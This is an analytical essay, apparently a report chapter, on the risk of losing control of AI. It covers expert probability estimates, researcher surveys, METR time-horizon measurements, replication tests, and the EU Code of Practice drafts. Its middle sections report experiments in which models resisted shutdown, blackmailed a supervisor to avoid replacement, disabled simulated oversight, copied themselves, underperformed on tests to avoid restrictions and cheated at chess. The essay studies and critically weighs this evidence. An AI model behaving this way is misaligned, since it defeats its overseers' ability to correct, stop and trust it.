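Comparing their separate figures before arguing about the total would help the two experts. In this example, they are furthest apart on propensity. If an experiment convinced the sceptic to raise that figure from 5% to 50%, the sceptic's total would rise from 0.3% to 3%. That would still be only a ninth of the other expert's estimate, and no further evidence about propensity would close the gap.

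Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is conditional on the previous ones. The figure for propensity must be the chance that a system capable of undermining control would tend to do so, which may be quite different from the chance for today's chatbots. The figure for deployment must be the chance that people deploy a system with both that capability and that tendency, which depends on whether they know about the tendency.

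Suppose the first expert thinks developers will detect a harmful propensity half the time, and that detection lowers the chance of dangerous deployment from 60% to 10%. The average chance of dangerous deployment is then 35%, and the total falls from 27% to about 16%. If developers detect the problem 90% of the time, the total is just under 7%. Evaluation awareness would raise the total, because a model that behaves well only during tests is harder to catch.

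People's responses to capable AI can also increase the risk. A more capable AI is more useful, so companies have more reason to connect it to important systems and give it broad permissions. A rise in the first figure could therefore raise the third.

Published estimates can affect the outcome too. If a government reads that the chance is 27% and restricts what agents may do, the chance goes down, and someone may later call the estimate alarmist. A low estimate can likewise depend on the assumption that people will take the danger seriously, in which case it is a poor reason to stop taking the danger seriously.

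Another difficulty is that the definition refers to "one or more" systems, and an expert who gives a low figure for a typical system may not have meant it to apply to all of them together. If each of twenty capable systems independently had a 5% chance of a harmful propensity, the chance that at least one had it would be about 64%. Real systems aren't independent, because developers use similar methods and data, so the chance would be between 5% and 64%.

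### The case that it won't happen

Both earlier editions described three groups of experts, including one that considered loss of control likely. The 2026 edition mentions only two groups, those who find such scenarios implausible and those who consider them likely enough to deserve attention given how severe they could be. The change may be stylistic, since experts who think loss of control is likely presumably also think it deserves attention.

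The report gives sceptics one sentence, which attributes two arguments to them, and four references. Two of these, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* and *Examining Popular Arguments against AI Existential Risk*, are reviews of sceptical arguments, and Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the international report, co-wrote one of them. The others are *Talking Existential Risk into Being*, by Westerstrand and colleagues, which is about AI hype, and *AI and the Falling Sky*, by Jecker and colleagues, from a journal of medical ethics. The works cited for the view that human extinction is plausible include a 2024 paper that Bengio co-wrote. The number of references doesn't show that sceptics are rare, because people who don't expect something to happen have less reason to write papers about it.

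One of the sceptics' arguments is that AI systems will never develop the capabilities needed to escape control. This argument would be stronger if the sceptics identified one of these capabilities and gave a reason why no system could develop it.

Their other argument is that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. This is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on the limits of future technology. An agent's owner can log what it does, require approval for risky actions and cut its access, and many plans fail if someone is watching. But monitoring has to work at careless companies too, and against systems that may be better at evading it than the ones people have practised on.

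Other sceptical arguments came up in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought its work was too dangerous. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* includes a reply from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. She objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and that this separates them from religious arguments.

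Khlaaf has a point. Hubinger's forecast has a deadline, but if humanity is still alive in 2036, someone who gave extinction a 10% or 15% chance can say that the more likely outcome happened, so a single forecast of this kind is nearly impossible to refute. The separate conditions are easier to test. Researchers can check whether models can copy themselves to new machines and whether they resist shutdown without being told to, and companies know what permissions they have given their agents. If models improved for ten years without growing trouble in any of these areas, that would count against a theory that predicted it in all of them.

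Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, is sceptical for practical reasons. Scripps News asked how an AI system could kill everyone, and one suggestion was an engineered virus. Xing replied that making one requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that the process fails if any part is wrong. He said that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

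Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered that a much smarter system might trick a human into building the virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that AI might use an automated laboratory. Both replies address who would do the work, but they do little to answer Xing's objection that the work usually fails whoever does it, unless one assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system would need far fewer attempts.

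Xing's objection is a good reason to doubt that AI could easily wipe out humanity with a virus, but it isn't a reason to doubt that people could lose control of AI, because the 2026 definition doesn't require any deaths. An agent that nobody could remove from the world's data centres would qualify even if it never used a laboratory.

### What surveys of AI researchers find

Bengio and colleagues cite two surveys to show that experts disagree, but give no figures from either. The larger is the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016 under Katja Grace. It goes to researchers who publish at leading conferences and in leading journals. The newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, so their answers can't reflect events in 2025 or 2026.

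In the survey's most quoted question, respondents estimate the probability that AI progress will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the new round the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

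The median estimate doubled but the mean hardly moved, so it would be misleading to report only that researchers' estimate doubled. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its mind. Across three versions of the question in the new round, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, barely enough to bring the median to 10%. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on how the survey worded the question.

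The mean is well above the median because 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. The typical researcher in the sample thinks catastrophe is unlikely but far from negligible.

The survey question covers a different set of outcomes from loss of control, although these numbers are often quoted as estimates of it. The question includes misuse, such as a dictator using obedient AI to wipe out humanity, but excludes an agent that escapes permanently and does limited damage, which meets the 2026 definition. The probability of loss of control could therefore be higher or lower than the survey's estimates.

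AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about one in ten. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Either people worried about AI or people excited about it may have been more likely to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

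The sample also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names. This could matter, because company researchers seem to expect more dramatic progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies, though so few interviews can at best suggest a difference. Despite this difference, 20 of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

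A bigger reason for caution is that the answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. The equivalent date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. Jobs consist largely of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them would take 56 years longer, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large either. If researchers are this inconsistent about their own field, the difference between an estimated 5% and 10% chance of extinction should carry little weight.

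Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question and reported critics' view that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, threats to privacy and other harms that AI already causes. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that people underestimate how robust the survey's methods are because of misunderstandings. Some framing bias seems likely given the 56-year gap, but nobody knows its size, and a different wording could in principle raise the answers as well as lower them.

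The extinction question is also a poor measure of what researchers worry about most. In the new round, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought so about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The results are compatible, since someone can think there is a 10% chance of disaster in the long run and still worry more about the fake videos already circulating.

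The figures also do not mean that most respondents favored slowing down. When respondents were asked what speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower.

Despite its faults, the survey is much better evidence than answers from people who happen to be available. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event about the dangers of AI gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question before anyone had spoken. In a series of video interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade Research, which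 made the videos, found its interviewees through personal contacts and admits that they aren't representative. Irving knows a great deal about AI, but a collection of such answers can't show what most experts think.

### The verdict on current systems

Bengio and colleagues conclude that the systems they examined showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected events. They could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Researchers had seen simple forms of deception and evasion in laboratory experiments, but the models usually made basic mistakes or got caught. To escape control permanently, a system would have to combine several of these abilities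 in the right order and over a long period, while people tried to stop it.

The verdict depends partly on tests, which evaluation awareness and reward hacking make less reliable. Some models have scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The systems seem unlikely to have been better at long tasks than they looked, because companies make money from agents that can finish a day's work, and their customers would have noticed if the agents could do this. Hidden ability is a more serious worry for skills that few customers ask for, such as evading a monitor.

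The assessment is also becoming outdated, since its evidence stops before December 2025. By the chapter's figures, the length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On that trend, it would have grown nearly threefold by October 2026. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Christiano's personal statement carries less weight than a reviewed assessment, but he was talking about newer systems, so he could be right even if the assessment was correct when it was published.

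Bengio and colleagues report that there is little detailed threat modelling, meaning step-by-step accounts of how a system might escape control and what could stop it, and that there are few estimates of how uncertain the forecasts of capability and propensity are. They also note that it is hard to say when a model would be dangerous enough to justify mandatory safeguards. Even with agreed thresholds, capabilities may combine in ways researchers don't yet understand, so a model could pass each test separately and still be dangerous.

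One option the chapter raises for governments in the meantime is to regulate the access and permissions that AI systems may have in different environments. A rule that kept agents out of power station control rooms would work even if nobody could tell which agents were misaligned, but it would also stop aligned agents from preventing blackouts.

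## The experiments and measurements cited as evidence

The 2026 report bases its assessment of current systems largely on laboratory studies, which can support claims of very different strength. A test in which the invoice agent copies itself to a second server shows only that the behaviour can occur. Estimating how often the agent would do it unprompted would take many runs under ordinary instructions. Even a good estimate wouldn't show whether the behaviour would persist in deployment, where the work is more routine, the firm has its own safeguards and the developer may have replaced the model since the test.

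Much of the dispute over this evidence is about researchers who show that something can happen but write as if they had shown that it will happen.

### Time horizons

The 2026 report's figure for agents, a doubling in task length about every seven months since 2019, comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks as fast as they can. For each model it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs:

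$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which the model has a 50% chance of success), and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

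In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the time horizons of 14 models. The horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five hours and twenty minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The estimated rate of growth depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
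|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The seven-month doubling time is correct as an average but understates the current speed. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an October 2025 article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, three of the 2026 report's leading writers, had already noted that the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August of that year. That means a doubling at least every four or five months. For a reader updating the report from December 2025 to October 2026, the seven-month trend implies nearly threefold growth, the trend since 2023 fivefold, and the trend since 2024 nearly elevenfold.

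Some of the acceleration comes from the tasks rather than the models. When METR changed its task suite, its estimates for the same models changed too. They fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that the new suite is better overall.

### The limits of the task suite

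METR needs tasks that a model can't do to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, and it has been running out of them. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

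In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite's results for the strongest models of 2026 are therefore closer to lower bounds than to precise estimates.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. By the formula, if *β* is 0.6 (a value chosen only for illustration), a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours and a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes. The 99% figure is a rough extrapolation, since METR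 would need many more very short tasks to measure it.

Unreliability makes an escape less likely, but many attempts can still make one probable. An escape that needed ten steps in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, would work about once in a thousand attempts. If a thousand agents each tried once, independently, there would be about a 62% chance that at least one got out, though the failed attempts would give people some warning.

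Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further than Marcus, arguing that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or endanger humanity. He criticises METR for timing a small and biased sample of people and for using contrived tasks. A computer has to be able to score each task, none of them involves other agents, and very few penalise mistakes. METR acknowledges much of this. Its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, so they probably take longer than a regular employee would, which inflates the models' horizons.

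A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The rise in horizons from a few minutes to several hours seems to be some evidence of growing ability. Timing a slow group of humans would inflate the horizons of old and new models alike, so it can't easily explain the rise. But the tasks are contrived, which is a serious weakness in evidence about loss of control. An agent evading the technicians who want to shut it down would have opponents, no automatic score and perhaps no second chance.

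Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

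Some of the growth in 2024 was across this easy stretch, so the 89-day figure probably overstates the progress. But the easy stretch doesn't explain all of the growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, both have horizons beyond 30 minutes, and the difference between them implies a doubling every 3.7 months.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,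 and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This unevenness isn't surprising, because developers can train models most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. How reassuring it is depends on the threat model. Copying a program to another machine is a task with a checkable answer, whereas deciding when to lie low, and for how long, takes judgement. A time horizon is also evidence only of what an agent can do when asked, so an agent with a one-month horizon might still stop when someone presses pause.

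### Replication tests

The ability to spread matters more directly for control, because a program with copies on many machines is hard to switch off. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for this ability. RepliBench divides spreading into four parts: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, acquiring a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. The institute tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families.

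The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it managed this in 9 of the 20. The bar is lenient. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will clear it, because

$$1-(1-0.07)^{10}\approx0.52$$

An escaped program might well get ten attempts at something, but on a real network the first nine could alert somebody.

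In the 2026 report's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on other tasks. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Scores then rose quickly, and by December 2025 the institute was reporting success rates of about 60% for the best models on its replication tests, compared with about 5% for models from 2023. It still thought a replication attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

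That caution is justified because the institute simulated some of the outside services and nobody was looking for the copies. Passing the parts separately is also easier than completing the whole task. With a 60% chance of passing each of four parts, a single attempt at all of them would succeed about 13% of the time, and a real attempt might involve far more than four parts.

RepliBench shows that models can perform many parts of replication when told to. It isn't designed to measure how often they would try unprompted, and the institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. The 2026 report cites at least one laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. This is evidence that such behaviour can occur, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

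### A misplaced coin and some convincing answers

The evidence on propensity starts with training. In a 2022 experiment that the international reports cite, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and continued to the end.

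The agent was still as good at getting past obstacles. But reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the feedback didn't favour the goal the researchers intended. When they put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, the agent made the mistake much less often. This fix is easy when developers know which detail to vary, but the developers of a general-purpose model can't list everything that happened to occur together in its training data.

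The experiment shows that a system can learn the wrong goal from correct feedback and pursue it competently. It used a small game-playing program, so we can't infer from it how often language models do the same.

In the other training study that the 2026 report describes, the feedback itself was faulty. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) used human approval to train language models on difficult reading questions and programming problems. The evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer. After the models were trained, the evaluators approved more of the answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

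Nobody had told these models to mislead anyone. Training made convincing answers more common because they earned approval whether or not they were right. The study is therefore better evidence about unprompted behaviour than most research on this subject. It resembles deployment in one important way, since developers do train models on human approval, but it is less realistic in another, because a programmer with enough time would run the code and see that it doesn't work. The danger is greatest for work that nobody has the time or knowledge to check.

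On more direct threats to control, the 2026 report says that researchers have elicited relatively simple deceptive outputs from recent models in the laboratory, where models have also disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. It adds that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. According to the report, deployed systems do not consistently show any of the capabilities relevant to loss of control.

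### The shutdown experiments

The most disputed results concern whether models let people switch them off. Palisade Research first reported its experiments in 2025. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines the fuller version that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. Schlatter's team gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a message saying that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The team counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

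Schlatter's team then tried clearer instructions. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt added that they should comply even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's resistance was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when the prompt said that shutdown had priority over everything else.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models produce their outputs, rebuilt the experiment and attributed the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. The user had asked the model to finish the maths problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without saying which mattered more. The team used a stricter test than Palisade's, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. With no advance instruction about shutdown, Google's Gemini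 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. With an instruction to allow the shutdown, it complied in 84%.

The team then told Gemini that this instruction took precedence over all others and that it should keep requesting problems. Compliance rose to 100%. It stayed at 100% when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which should have lowered compliance if Gemini had a survival instinct. Gemini also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had finished the problems. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500 runs under the clarified instructions.

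Gemini's written reasoning fits this account. In the version with the advance instruction, the reasoning in 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

This is strong evidence against a general survival drive in the models that DeepMind tested. It doesn't refute Palisade's results, partly because DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, the model that kept resisting after the simpler clarifications. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which could mean 3,000 refusals in a million attempts to stop an agent.

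The two teams disagree less than this exchange suggests. A member of Palisade's team has said that the team never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive, and that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. Some alignment researchers think this is bad enough, since the coffee robot doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown either. They doubt that developers can foresee every case of this kind and add an instruction for each.

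Those on the other side reply that a prompt that gives a model a goal can also limit that goal. If the model obeys a plain-English instruction to put stopping first, the problem is much smaller than it would be if the model carried the goal from one conversation to the next. The maths experiment can't settle this because every goal in it came from the instructions.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer catastrophe from the experiment. No model was in a position to cause significant harm, it was a single study of a single task, the resistance came largely from one model out of thirteen, and DeepMind eliminated it by clarifying the instructions. The third reason applies only to the results after Schlatter's team clarified the instructions. Before that, three models resisted about nine times in ten. His other points are fair, and the 88% to 95% figures measure how often models resisted in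 one unusual situation, not how often they resist shutdown in general.

Thorstad also describes a different kind of shutdown experiment, which Anthropic ran in 2025. Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In a later variation, Anthropic tested several models, gave them no explicit goal, and told them that the system replacing them had the same aims as they did. Most of them still resorted to blackmail.

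The conflict between finishing a task and shutting down can't explain that variation, because there was no task to finish. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. The original scenario put the model under strong pressure and left it few other ways of reaching its goal, so the result shows that the behaviour is possible but doesn't estimate how often supervisors would face it.

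### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that much of the research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, repeats the mistakes of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, which takes these risks seriously and runs its own tests for them.

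A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs from American Sign Language and thrilled her trainers by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day travel to Africa with him and interpret for the apes there. Unlike the other researchers, Terrace recorded every session for statistical analysis, and he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing. In his most famous sentence, which was 16 signs long, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. Funding for the research ended after Terrace published his findings.

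Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on good stories in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out, by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story tend to leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they discuss as evidence of scheming had gone through formal peer review.

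Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies lack a proper control condition. Models make mistakes, so researchers who treat any departure from perfect behaviour as a sign of something sinister will always find such signs. In one chess experiment, o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the researchers' definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when such moves could also be the result of poor play.

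They also argue that, without a theory of what separates scheming from following confused instructions, a frightening cover story can make an ordinary result look like a discovery. A model told to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut itself down has two conflicting instructions and may waver between them. It may also waver if a researcher tells it to recommend one dessert and then says that another is better. The two experiments have the same structure, but nobody would cite the second as evidence of existential risk.

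This is a good objection to saying that a model "wants to survive", but a weaker objection to worrying about shutdown. An agent may waver over whether to stop making payments for reasons as mundane as those that make it waver over dessert, but the firm still loses money.

They also object to mentalistic language, such as "understand that they are scheming", and counted 137 uses of words like "pretending" in a single preprint. They compare models to actors, whose willingness to play gangsters on stage doesn't predict what they will do at home. The comparison fits a chatbot in an invented scenario, but it is less reassuring for the invoice agent, which has access to a working bank account. The 2026 report defines capabilities only by outputs and effects, so the objection to mentalistic language counts against some famous papers and headlines more than against the report.

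### Replies to the critique

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several objections, including that a single example is enough if the aim is to identify worst cases. They agree that anecdotes are useful for pointing out dangers, but insist that someone must then repeat the test. A tennis player who calls one good serve out may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of such calls suggests cheating.

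They concede another objection, that the comparison breaks down because chimpanzees, unlike AI models, didn't get cleverer every few months. A study with every conceivable control might come out after its models had become obsolete, so they accept that researchers will sometimes have to publish early, but they think the field does so too often.

They object more firmly to the argument that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence. They say that judging evidence by how bad its implications would be encourages groupthink, and that the whole field suffers when weak claims turn out to be wrong. That seems right, though a government may still have to act before the evidence is strong.

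Their reply on capability is less satisfactory. They argue that a model that can scheme but has no tendency to do so is a much smaller risk, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. But the 2026 definition of loss of control includes a system that someone has instructed to undermine control, and a compliant model would follow that instruction.

The member of Palisade's team also defended existence proofs but admitted their limits. There are so many possible prompts that a researcher who searches long enough can probably find one that produces almost any behaviour, so it matters how hard the researcher looked. Palisade found shutdown resistance on roughly its second attempt. The same reasoning applies to reassuring results, since DeepMind also adjusted its prompt before it reached 100%. Readers can't conclude much from either number without knowing how many other prompts the researchers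 tried.

To estimate how often a behaviour occurs unprompted, Summerfield and colleagues recommend varying how directly the instructions suggest it, comparing matched conditions, testing many models and scenarios, and fixing the analysis in advance. These steps would help, but evaluation awareness would remain a problem. If a model can tell the experiment from ordinary use, even a perfectly designed study may measure only how often the model misbehaves when it is being tested.

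### Which results newer models have overtaken

The capability results go out of date fastest. The 2026 report's statement that agents reliably fail on longer tasks was based on models from 2025. Bengio et al. cited a two-hour time horizon in October 2025, but Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, though that estimate is very imprecise. The failures on open-ended work in METR's November update are a better guide to what agents still can't do.

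The replication results in the 2026 report are also out of date. They come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the UK institute had updated its own figures before the report appeared. The results don't show whether newer models still fail the same identity checks.

The shutdown percentages describe o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 and other models that their developers have since replaced. They can't be assumed to hold for newer models, whose rates could be higher or lower. After a bad result, a developer can train against that particular behaviour, so a newer model might pass the maths test without being any more likely to stop in other situations.

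The coin experiment and the study of human feedback are still relevant to newer models, because neither result depends on how capable a particular model was. Each shows a way training can go wrong, and developers still train models on feedback that can fail in both ways.

None of these studies establishes that a behaviour would persist in deployment. The human feedback study comes closest, and the agent incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence than any of the experiments.

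## The EU Code of Practice and American state laws

Bengio and colleagues can leave "extremely costly" vague because their report is not legally binding. When a law uses the term "loss of control", a company and its regulator may interpret it differently, and that difference can determine whether the company is allowed to sell its model.

### From Bletchley to the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024. Its Recital 110 notes that international approaches have identified a need to watch for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley Declaration uses the same phrase, which leaves out deliberate and passive loss of control.

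The recital also lists models that copy themselves or train other models, and here it doesn't mention intent. A model that copies itself because a criminal told it to would fit this item but not the phrase from Bletchley.

A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties. Article 55 is binding and requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact can result from the models' reach or from their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough for Article 55 to apply if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

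None of this explains what an issue of control is. That was left to the Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts wrote with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### The wording in the three drafts

The first draft of the Code came out on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) defines loss of control as issues related to "the inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models". The definition is nearly circular, and it doesn't specify who must be unable to control the model or whether harm must follow. The draft lists automated AI research as a separate risk, on the grounds that it could speed up development unpredictably.

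Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* renamed the risk "loss of human oversight" and defined it as an inability to "oversee and control" powerful autonomous AI that might, as a result, threaten public safety or cause another systemic risk. The first draft's definition had not mentioned consequences. A harmless program on a forgotten server would have met the first definition if it was powerful enough, but probably not the second.

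The new name was broader than the old one, because people can lose oversight of a system they could still switch off, for example when it makes decisions faster than anyone can read them. The second draft also moved automated AI research under the same heading, so a research system that greatly accelerated AI development could count as a loss of human oversight even if its owner fully controlled it.

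The drafters published their criteria for choosing the risks. One was recognition by major international frameworks, and their examples included the interim report that Bengio chaired. Bengio also chaired one of the three working groups on systemic risk, so the Code's inclusion of loss of control doesn't independently confirm the international reports. Another criterion was that a model's provider could meaningfully assess the risk. This may help explain why passive loss of control never got its own entry, because a company that trains models can't easily find out whether a hospital's doctors still know how to work without AI. The second draft asked providers to consider risks to human agency and society's reliance on a small number of models, but only as possible additions to the main list.

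In a note, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, questioned whether the list belonged in the Code. It suggested that its own guidelines might be a better place for the list, because the legal meaning of systemic risk has to be the same for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code.

The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It restored the name "loss of control" for one of four risks that every signatory had to assess, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped the numerical performance indicators. One of these was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target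 of 100%. Dropping that indicator mattered little, because a company could have met the target by setting every level far too high.

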